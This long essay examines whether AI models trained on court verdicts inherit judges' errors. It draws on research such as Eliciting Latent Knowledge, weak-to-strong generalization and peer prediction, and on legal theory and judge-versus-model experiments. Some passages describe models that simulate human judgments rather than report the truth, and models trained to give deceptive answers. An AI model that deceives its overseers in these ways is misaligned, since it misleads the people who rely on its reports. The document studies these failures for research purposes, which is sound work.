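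Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to tolerate more errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, have another AI system point out how the person might be mistaken, or recheck the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter. Rechecking works better for rare slips than for a mistake that courts repeat in thousands of cases, because no single one of those cases would have an unusually large influence.

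In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to propose training methods that would produce the translator. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each of the main approaches. One approach rewards a reporter whose answers change when the hidden facts change but the footage doesn't. A simulator could earn that reward by choosing at random among the explanations a person would consider possible. These worst-case arguments show that a method could fail, but not how often real models behave this way.

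### Why a model might not copy the errors

A model that understands a case file already has some picture of what happened. Reporting that picture may be simpler than also learning how judges react to confident witnesses, nervous defendants and missing documents. If so, a modest amount of training might produce the translator even if some labels are wrong. Errors that follow no pattern in the files also give the simulator no advantage.

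But the truth isn't always simpler to report. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. They imagine people living in this world who see only how many cells are on in each large block. These people describe what they see in terms of objects, such as one that always moves diagonally. A translator that puts the facts into these terms has to store the exact pattern of cells in each object, which grows in proportion to the object's size. The people's own rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating the people is simpler than translating the facts.

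The same could be true of courts. "Convict if the eyewitness is confident" is a much shorter rule than an account of how lighting, stress and police line-ups affect memory. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which kind of answer a real model learns.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The best-known experiments began at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, and a copy of the larger model on correct ones. The main result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

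share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (larger model with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and a model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and that model. A student that scores no higher than its supervisor has recovered none of the gap.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

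The students corrected some errors but copied others. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they repeated some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging for today's much more capable models.

The amount of training also matters. In the chatbot task, students far stronger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before completing one full pass through the data. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, simple training on the supervisor's labels should produce perfect imitation and no improvement over the supervisor. This is a concern for legal data sets such as the Chinese one with 2.7 million cases, where the same kind of error can appear many times.

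Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by changing the loss function to reward confident predictions, even when these contradicted the label. On the language questions, this raised GPT-4's typical recovery to nearly 80%. The method requires assuming what share of answers should be "yes". Half was reasonable for these balanced questions, but for unbalanced data Burns and colleagues recommend using the share in the supervisor's answers. For verdicts, this would be the court's conviction rate. The student's predictions could then differ from the court's verdicts in individual cases, but the method would start from the assumption that the court convicted the right share of defendants.

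A further experiment used artificial supervisors with different kinds of error. Some made errors in patterns that the student could reproduce exactly, some made random errors, and some made a mixture of the two. Students generally outperformed their supervisors by more when the errors were harder to imitate. The confidence method could still help when the errors were easy to imitate.

### Which errors a student inherits

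Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why the kind of error matters. They divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest version of their theory, the student inherits all of the first part and filters out the second:

student's error = error with correct labels + inherited error

In one example, two groups of supervisors each have an average squared error of 5. A student trained by the first group has an error of 3, because it can't represent that group's largest mistakes. A student trained by the second group can represent its supervisors' largest mistakes, and has an error of 6.

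Suppose judges are harsher late in the day and also trust confident eyewitnesses too much. A model that sees the witness statements but not the time of the hearing could filter out the first error but would copy the second. A model that reads whole case files can represent many more patterns than one with a few dozen variables, so on this theory it would filter out fewer errors. But Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer mistakes. This may be because their students trained only briefly, while this part of the theory assumes unlimited data.

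Li and Cai also prove that comparing supervisors with one another can't reveal an error they all share. They construct two situations in which the truth differs but each supervisor's answers stay the same. In the first situation, the best student comes from giving one supervisor five-eighths of the weight and the other three-eighths. In the second, these weights are reversed. Telling which situation applies requires correct labels. Comparing judges with juries, or asylum judges with one another, has the same limit.

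The number of correct labels needed to choose the weights depends on how many supervisors are being compared and how noisy the labels are, but not on the size of the student. This helps when the truth can be established in only a few cases, although a small random sample may miss rare types of case. Li and Cai's results apply to linear models, including a linear layer added to a larger network whose other parts stay fixed. They tested these results only on artificial data.

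Another approach is *label refinement*, in which the strong model tries to improve the weak supervisor's labels by reading some labelled examples, answering each question afresh and then training on its own answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that both refinement and direct training on the weak supervisor's labels can leave an error that no amount of extra data removes.

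In their setting, the strong model has to infer from the examples which of several ways of answering is wanted. The examples contain mistakes, so it sometimes infers the wrong one. If this happens 10% of the time, 10% of the refined labels come from the wrong way of answering, however many labels the model produces. A developer who showed a model a series of past verdicts and asked it to reconsider a new case could have the same problem, since the model might infer that the task was to predict verdicts.

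Somerstep and colleagues show that a third procedure, called deconvolution, would reach the right answer in the same setting. It estimates how the errors mixed the different ways of answering and then reverses the mixing, much as one can correct a biased score when the error rates are known. It requires detailed assumptions about how the data arise, and Somerstep and colleagues call it idealized and possibly impractical. In their test on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from direct training on weak labels. Refinement did worse than training on answers from a capable model.

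### Learning which labels to trust

If only some labels are reliable, a developer could try to keep just those. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate whether a supervisor's answer is right, using the supervisor's internal activity just after it answers. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the supervisor's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

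| Task and student | No extra training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The filter nearly closed the gap to correct labels in the first two rows. In mathematics, it did so with a supervisor that solved fewer than 5% of the competition problems, although random weak labels were almost as good. In chess, one student did better with trusted weak labels than with the official answers, while the other remained 13 points behind.

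Part of the first chess student's success came from mistakes in the official answers. When the data set marked the supervisor's move as wrong, a chess program often rated that move above the official one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced these moves with the official ones, changing about 5% of the labels, and the student's score fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. A model can therefore benefit from departing from its answer key, but courts have no equivalent of the chess program to show when the key is wrong.

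The method would also be hard to transfer to verdicts. It relies on the supervisor's internal activity, which can't be read from a human judge, so a developer would have to use a model that had processed the same case file. The developer would need cases in which the truth was known, because a filter trained on ordinary verdicts would learn to accept whatever courts usually decide. Training the filter on quiz questions instead would be risky, because the method worked less well when the type of task changed. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also warn that the method may amplify biases in the supervisor's internal activity.

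### Avoiding the doubtful labels altogether

Some methods for getting correct answers from a model use no labels on the difficult cases. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no labels at all. One version adds "true" to one copy of a claim and "false" to another, then searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that gives the two copies confident and opposite scores. *Easy-to-hard* training uses correct labels on simple questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the model will apply the same idea of truth to harder ones. Both methods would appeal to courts if they worked, because neither would learn from disputed verdicts.

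Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods and found none reliable. Something other than truth may stand out more in the model's internal activity. In one test, each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, plus a remark that some character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods became less accurate by more than ten percentage points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A criminal file that repeats the prosecutor's belief in the defendant's guilt could mislead a model in a similar way.

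Unbalanced data also caused problems. When 99% or all of the training examples of computer commands were safe, the methods that relied on those examples were not good at detecting malicious commands, and none had an AUC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard method, which didn't use those examples, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Criminal data sets made up almost entirely of convictions are similarly unbalanced.

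The methods' confidence was also about as high on political opinions as on mathematics. The same difficulty may arise in sentencing and child custody, where judges have discretion.

Canavan and colleagues tested models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and did not let them reason step by step, so stronger models may do better. They also warn more generally that a method could track the wrong thing without anyone noticing, because people would use these methods mainly where they had no correct answers to check against.

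*Peer prediction* takes yet another approach and scores answers by how well they help to predict other people's answers. Economists developed it to reward honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

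log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

The person who gives the second answer scores 0.69 if it raises the probability from 20% to 40%, and −0.69 if it lowers the probability to 10%. When all participants start with the same beliefs, no one can expect to score higher by lying while everyone else is honest, and no other stable set of strategies gives a higher expected score than honesty. The result holds approximately for large, varied groups whose beliefs differ.

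To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert model was only about a sixtieth of its size. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

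The method rewards people for saying what they believe, which helps against lies but not against honest mistakes. If nine judges out of ten sincerely trust mistaken witnesses too much, a "guilty" verdict scores well because it predicts the others' verdicts, while the tenth judge's correct "not guilty" scores badly. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed answer can also help the expert predict other people's mistakes. Their models wrote out their reasoning, typically in 300 to 1,000 words, but a bare verdict would give the expert little information for predicting those mistakes.

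Their experiments with dishonest majorities show a related weakness. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, the results became mixed only when three of the four were deceptive. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

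### From small models' mistakes to judges' mistakes

Most of these experiments use mistakes made by small models, or lies that researchers told a model to produce, on questions with known answers. A small model often gets a question wrong because the question is too hard for it, and a larger model may not easily reproduce such errors. Human mistakes may be easier to copy. Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behaviour well, which would make them more likely to learn to imitate people than the models in their experiments were to imitate a small model. A judge's habits may be especially easy to learn because language models have already been trained on many court judgments.

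The language models had also read human text about many of the subjects they were tested on, which may have made the right answers easier to elicit. The researchers checked this with image models that had learned without labels. These models still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on earlier exposure to human answers. But the correct labels in that test were ordinary names for things in photographs, whereas for many criminal cases the only public account of what happened is the court's.

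The arguments of Christiano and colleagues and of Li and Cai apply most directly to courts, because they don't depend on who made the mistakes. Both imply that a model trained on enough verdicts will tend to copy errors that judges share and that follow a pattern in the files. The more hopeful results could apply to errors that differ from judge to judge, and perhaps to verdicts that conflict with strong evidence in the file. In those cases, a model's general knowledge might outweigh a limited number of wrong labels. But that knowledge isn't neutral, since the small model in the Korean study classified most acquitted defendants as guilty without any training on verdicts.

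None of these experiments directly tested whether a language model trained on verdicts copies their errors. To do that, researchers would train a model on verdicts and then ask it about convictions that DNA later called into question, such as the 29 from Virginia. They would have to compare its answers with those of the same model before that training, and make sure that it had never read about the exonerations.

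## The case for and against the verdict as the right target

Even if developers could stop a model from copying courts' errors, they would still have to decide whether it should predict the verdict or the truth. One tradition in legal thought holds that knowing the law means knowing what courts will do. Another regards a trial as an attempt to find out what happened, so a wrong verdict is a bad training label. Some critics reject both targets because they think no prediction, however accurate, should decide a person's case.

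### Law as a prediction of what courts will do

Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, defined the law in *The Path of the Law* (1897) as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". His starting point was that people pay lawyers to learn when they risk coming up against the power of the state. He advised students to look at the law as a "bad man" would, meaning someone who is indifferent to morality but wants to stay out of prison and keep his money. For that man, a legal duty is a forecast that a court will make him suffer if he does or fails to do something.

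A client deciding whether to settle needs a forecast of the verdict. Suppose a worker would receive $20,000 if she won her claim, a trial would cost her $4,000 either way, and her employer offers $5,000. If tribunals accept 40% of claims like hers, going to trial is worth $4,000 on average, so she does better to take the offer. If 80% of such claims were in fact justified, that would be a good reason to reform the tribunals, but the advice to her would be the same. Her settlement would then be low because of the tribunals' errors, even though no tribunal had heard her claim.

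Holmes's account works less well for the person who has to decide the case. A lower-court judge can predict what the appeal court would do, but the judges of the highest court have no higher court to predict. If they followed a model's forecast of their own rulings, the forecast would come true because they followed it.

The definition also makes anything that influences a court part of the law. Holmes remarks that a lawyer doesn't mention the white hat a client wore when making a contract, because the hat won't affect what the court does. If local judges ruled against people in white hats, the lawyer would have to mention the hat, and a model trained on their rulings would use it. The same goes for a defendant's race. This information helps someone deciding whether to go to trial, but a judge should not act on it.

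Holmes wanted students to set morality aside only for the purpose of learning the law as a business, and said that the distinction between law and morality might lose its importance from a wider point of view. *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (Luban, 1997) argues that a taste for radical rhetoric led Holmes to overstate his conclusions.

H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) answers the prediction theory with the example of a game that has an official scorer. Players who keep count as they go are applying the scoring rule, not guessing what the scorer will announce, and the scorer is supposed to apply the same rule. The scorer's ruling is final, but it can still be wrong. Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer can't make a mistake.

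If a model learns from the calls of a tennis umpire who regularly calls good serves out on the far line, it will learn to do the same. A camera can show that those serves were in, whereas there would be nothing to correct in a game of scorer's discretion, where whatever the scorer rules is right by definition.

Hart conceded that a game can change if everyone keeps accepting rulings that break its rules. This matters more for questions of law than for questions of fact. If officials and courts read a benefit rule in a certain way for long enough, their reading may become the law, which would make their decisions correct labels. Verdicts cannot change past events, such as whether one man struck another outside a bar.

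Verdicts also have a stronger claim to be the right target where judges have real discretion. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that Hart accepted such discretion but denied that it turned judging into "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. In a 1956 essay, Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule, according to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*. On this view, a judge who chooses a sentence on a whim makes a mistake, even if nobody can name the right sentence.

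Finality is another argument for using the verdict as the target. Courts have to end disputes, and the state must treat an acquitted defendant as not guilty, whatever a model predicts from the evidence. But finality protects a decision about the people in that case. It doesn't justify repeating a mistaken verdict in someone else's case, which may happen when the verdict becomes a training label.

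Equal treatment is a better argument for using the verdict as the target. A model can give identical files identical scores, a consistency the two San Francisco asylum judges did not achieve. But if officials usually misread irregular wages, a model trained on their decisions would treat all honest people with such wages alike, but worse than honest people with steady wages.

### Models that outperform the people they copy

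The best empirical support for learning from human decisions comes from psychology. Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, some still in training. They had read the personality test results of 861 patients and rated how likely each was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of the test scores. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to fit the formula, yet it matched them better than most of the psychologists did.

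*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) compared these formulas with others for the same patients. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the diagnoses, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Method | Average correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The psychologists | 0.28 |
| Formulas fitted to the psychologists' ratings | 0.31 |
| A formula giving every test score equal weight | 0.34 |
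| A formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The formulas did better than the psychologists because they were consistent. A psychologist's rating has a part that follows the test scores in a regular way and a part that varies with mood, fatigue or chance. The formula keeps only the regular part. If the rest has nothing to do with the patient's condition, then

psychologist's accuracy = formula's accuracy × consistency

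where accuracy is the correlation with the diagnoses and consistency is the correlation between the formula and the psychologist's ratings. For example, a formula with an accuracy of 0.50 and a consistency of 0.80 implies that the psychologist's accuracy is 0.40.

The formula still copies systematic errors, such as always giving too much weight to one test score. In Dawes's comparison, removing inconsistency raised the correlation by 0.03, and learning from the diagnoses raised it by another 0.15. Even equal weights, which required no expert ratings, did slightly better than copying the experts. The diagnoses were also clinical decisions, so the last row doesn't show how well a formula could predict the patients' true condition.

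Later reviews found the same advantage in many other fields. Colin Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) concluded that models of experts usually do a little better than the experts. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, in *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008), pooled results from 249 tasks in 86 articles and found that replacing people with models of their own judgments tends to help.

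Legal decisions contain the kind of inconsistency that such models remove. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the order of the evidence can influence how legal professionals, including judges, assess a criminal case. Law professors are not fully consistent either. *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes a study in which AI grades sometimes agreed with a professor's grades almost as well as the professor's own later regrades did.

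In Goldberg's experiment, the psychologists and the formulas had the same test scores. But a trial judge also hears witnesses answer questions, and some of what looks like inconsistency may be a response to evidence that never reached the file. A model of the judge would discard that response along with the effects of fatigue. Whether the model did better than the judge would then depend on how much of what it discarded was useful.

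### Trials as a way of finding the truth

Alvin Goldman's *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) evaluates institutions by how well they lead people to true beliefs and treats accurate verdicts as the main purpose of a trial. On this view, a court's procedures are a means to accurate verdicts, and one can ask whether a different method would be more accurate. A model that just reproduced the court's verdicts would add only speed and consistency.

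In *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006), Larry Laudan distinguishes material guilt, which means that the defendant committed the crime, from probatory guilt, which means that the prosecution proved it. He also separates making fewer mistakes from dividing the remaining ones between false convictions and false acquittals. Better evidence reduces the total, while a higher standard of proof prevents some false convictions but causes a larger number of false acquittals.

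John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) clarifies when a verdict could be correct by definition. In *pure procedural justice*, there is no standard for the right result apart from the procedure. If people freely make fair bets, for example, any resulting distribution of money is fair. Rawls uses the criminal trial as an example of *imperfect procedural justice*. Courts should convict only defendants who committed the crime, which is a standard independent of the procedure, but no procedure can guarantee that courts will meet that standard.

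If trials were like fair bets, no verdict reached by the proper procedure could be a wrong label. But Rawls also points out that in pure procedural justice the procedure has to be carried out. A casino can't pay out according to a forecast of who would have won. So this view gives a model no authority to replace the trial, even though it treats verdicts as correct labels. If trials are imperfect, replacing part of the procedure could be justified in principle, but only by showing that the replacement comes closer to the independent standard for a correct verdict, which agreement with past verdicts can't show.

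A model that estimated the truth would still need a standard of proof. Suppose it gives a defendant a probability p of being guilty, and that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Convicting then has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p), and acquitting has an expected cost of p. Convicting is better only when

p > 10/11, or about 91%

If the two mistakes were equally bad, as civil courts roughly assume, the threshold would be 50%. Someone has to choose how to weigh the mistakes against each other, because the facts of the case can't settle it. A model trained on verdicts learns the courts' choice along with their factual errors.

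The ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on the cases that come before the court as well as on the threshold, so a threshold of 91% does not guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If 100 defendants each had a 95% probability of guilt, the court would convict all of them, including about five innocent people, and acquit nobody.

Courts should arguably also refuse to act on some probabilities, however accurate. L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. Any spectator picked at random probably got in without paying, yet it seems wrong to hold that person liable without evidence about what they did. Training a model to predict the truth instead of the verdict doesn't solve this problem. A perfectly calibrated model could still give a person a high score because of what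 others like them did, so the law would also have to specify which inputs are acceptable.

Accuracy competes with other aims. Hasday (2025) quotes the judge and economist Richard Posner's view that procedure should minimize the cost of wrong decisions plus the cost of running the system. Courts exclude some reliable evidence to protect people from illegal searches, even though this leads to more errors. A developer could respect that rule by keeping such evidence out of the model's inputs but using it to check the labels of old cases. The labels would then be closer to the truth than the verdicts, and the state still couldn't use evidence from an illegal search against a new defendant.

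### Judges and language models applying the same rule

*Judge AI*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025), shows how far judges' decisions can differ from correct application of the law. Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy more than to precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o.

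Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o act more like a judge by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Neither instruction worked, they report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Even when told to make the prediction that Holmes's client would want, it gave the textbook answer.

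The second experiment tested how judges decide which state's law applies when people from one US state have a car accident in another. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law in a fictitious case of this kind. Each judge imagined sitting in either Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the place of the accident under a fixed rule, or South Dakota, where they apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a looser standard. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

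The judges had realistic materials and 50 minutes, but Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced their decisions. Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), and GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The judges had done so 52% of the time, which is close to chance, though with only 61 judges the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

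A score near 50% can come from patterned errors as well as from guessing. In Klerman and Spamann's summary, judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule instead. If all 61 judges had followed the older rule whichever state they were in, about half would have been right. The judges also showed some bias towards plaintiffs. A model trained on their decisions would learn both patterns of error.

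The result shows that predicting a ruling and applying the law correctly are different targets. A lawyer who used GPT-5's correct answers to forecast these judges' rulings would have been right 52% of the time. A model that had learned the judges' habits would probably have forecast the rulings better but applied the law worse.

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT would be a better judge than a human. They argue that human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like a student, and that few people think students judge better than experienced professionals. Posner asked the audience at an April 2026 lecture whether they would want law students to be judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

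That argument is incomplete, since experienced judges may differ from students for reasons other than wisdom. They may have forgotten a doctrine they rarely use, or formed habits that nobody corrects. If judges depart from the rule out of wisdom, their departures should follow something that matters morally. In the war crimes case, the departures followed sympathy for the defendant, which some people would call mercy. In the car accident case, the sympathetic party did no better than the unsympathetic one. Wisdom therefore explains the war crimes result more plausibly than the car accident result.

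Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a loose standard may be using discretion that the law allows. This defence could apply under South Dakota's standard but hardly under Wyoming's rule, which leaves judges little discretion. The judges were somewhat more likely to follow the law under the Wyoming rule, but the difference was small and could be due to chance.

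Not all judges see themselves as free to depart from rules. In an interview by Norton and Rapoport, Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, says that if the law and evidence compel her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". She also describes reading the briefs, doing her own research and discussing the issues with her law clerks before deciding. Testing judges by giving them fifty minutes alone with a packet of documents may therefore make them look less accurate than they are.

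GPT-5's perfect score is also limited evidence because it comes from variations on a single fictitious dispute with a fairly clear legal answer. Klerman and Spamann published their experiment before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model's training data may have included it. The materials also gave the facts of the accident, so the score doesn't show that GPT-5 could tell which of two witnesses was lying.

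### Counting departures from the verdict as errors

In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real criminal cases and treated the court's judgment as correct. For each of 256 cases from 18 countries, lawyers and law professors wrote out the court's judgment and two wrong ones. One of the wrong judgments applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the other relied on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers then compared the type of outcome and the length of the sentence to see which of the three judgments each model's decision was closest to.

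GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment in 120 of 128 test cases. Seven of its eight misses were closest to the rigid judgment. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.6, had 53 misses in total, 39 of them closest to the rigid judgment. Three models with downloadable weights had 185 misses, 125 of them closest to the judgment with unsupported grounds. The stronger models made far fewer errors, and their errors resembled GPT-4o's formalism.

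Whether a rigid answer is an error depends on how one views verdicts. If a court gave a lighter sentence because of a defendant's circumstances, the benchmark treats that sentence as the right balance. If the court was simply too lenient, a model that followed the statute would still lose the point.

Formalism also doesn't guarantee that different models agree. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Holmes would have sided with GPT-5, at least as a matter of law, since he thought a contract only obliged you to perform or pay damages. If two courts used these two models,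 each could treat its own litigants consistently while the courts differed as widely as the asylum judges did.

### Objections to deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues object more broadly to using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then using that prediction to make decisions about them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight important applications to study closely, including COMPAS. They concluded that all eight had the same problems, which redesigning the systems would not easily fix. In their view, developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

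Some criticisms of predictive systems concern the target. What developers can measure often differs from what decision-makers care about, and training data seldom match the people a system will judge. Better labels would help with these problems, but even perfect labels wouldn't resolve other criticisms. A correct prediction that a defendant will miss a court date doesn't show that detention is the right response, because a text message reminder might be enough. People also need a meaningful way to contest a decision, and providing one uses up much of the time and money that automation was meant to save.

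The argument is strongest for decisions about the future, such as bail and child protection. It applies less well to fraud, where the person has already either broken the rules or kept to them. If the law tells a judge deciding bail to consider whether a defendant will flee, the judge has to make a prediction even without a model, and leaving out the model doesn't make that prediction more accurate or easier to contest.

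In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviourism* (2018), Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell criticize research that predicts judgments from patterns of words, such as the early study of the European Court of Human Rights, for treating judges as devices that turn inputs into outputs. Their objection also applies when the question is about past facts. Courts are supposed to respond to arguments and give reasons that the parties can understand and challenge. A forecast that "claims like yours usually fail" may be accurate, but it contains no reason that the claimant can challenge.

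Language models can now write reasons, but this weakens the objection only if the reasons are sound and explain the decision. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model reliably reproduced the structure of the Court's analysis, but its substantive reasoning was shallow, and its correct predictions mostly matched the most common outcome. Instructions written by experts made its reasoning more complete but did not make its predictions more accurate.

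Human judges don't always reveal their real reasons. Published opinions give formal legal reasons, but experience, politics and sympathy may also have affected the result, which Posner calls the "paradox of the official story". A language model trained on those opinions learns the official story. A model trained to predict verdicts from case files learns more about what judges actually do, but it gives no reasons. In a close case, Posner would still want a human to decide, so that people could argue about the decision.

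Several legal systems reserve the decision for a person. When a court decision assesses someone's conduct, French data protection law bars the court from basing it on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Canada's Federal Court promised in December 2023 not to use automated decision-making tools for its judgments without first consulting the public. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity.

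American courts have been less systematic. In February 2026, a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge's description of using AI as an aid in a Texas election law case. Its opinion quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to Reason's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The comment did not set a rule about which tools judges may use. People who suspect that a judge has substituted AI for legal judgment may have little recourse beyond an appeal. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that another federal court upheld the immunity of a judge accused of leaving an entire ruling to AI.

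Private arbitration may change faster than the courts. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform meant to make rulings quicker and much cheaper. Two companies that knowingly agree to accept its decision are a little like Rawls's gamblers, because part of the decision's authority comes from their consent. Criminal defendants and people who apply for welfare because they can't pay the rent have given no such consent.

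Even when a judge makes the final decision, it matters what an advisory model is trained to predict, because a judge who defers to a score learned from old verdicts can repeat their errors. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring developers of high-risk systems, including those that help judges assess facts and apply the law, to examine their training data for bias. But that examination can't reveal biased labels unless it includes some cases in which the truth is known.

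## Measuring the truth afresh: random audits, blind re-decision and surveys

Institutions can create cases where the truth is better known, for example by auditing randomly chosen people or having several officials decide the same file. Every method has drawbacks, and none removes error completely.

### Random audits of American tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) carries out two kinds of audit. Operational audits cover returns that its rules, risk scores or staff flag as suspicious. In research audits, examiners check nearly every line of a random sample of returns. About 2% of the audits for tax year 2014 were research audits.

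*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others, and why. The study combines about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 operational audits with nearly 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014.

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first was a weighted average that counts someone with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, which mixes the groups and understates the gap. The second was a straight line relating audits to the probabilities, from which they took the values at 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap because, among people of the same race, the IRS audited those with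 a higher estimated probability of being Black more often. The researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to confirm that the two methods err in opposite directions. The true audit rate for Black taxpayers should therefore be between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate for others.

Most of this gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers based on their income and the children who live with them. Computers chose the vast majority of the audited returns in this group, without using race as an input.

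To test whether the IRS audited Black claimants more because they underreported more tax, Elzayn and colleagues compared audit rates among claimants who underreported by the same amount. At every level of underreporting, the IRS had audited Black claimants more often. The calculation needs research audits as well as operational ones, because operational audits show only what the IRS found on returns it already suspected, while research audits show how common each amount of underreporting is among all claimants. For example, if 10% of a group underreport by a certain amount, 20% of its audited members do, and the IRS audits 3% of the group, then it audits 6% of those who underreport by that amount (20% × 3% ÷ 10%).

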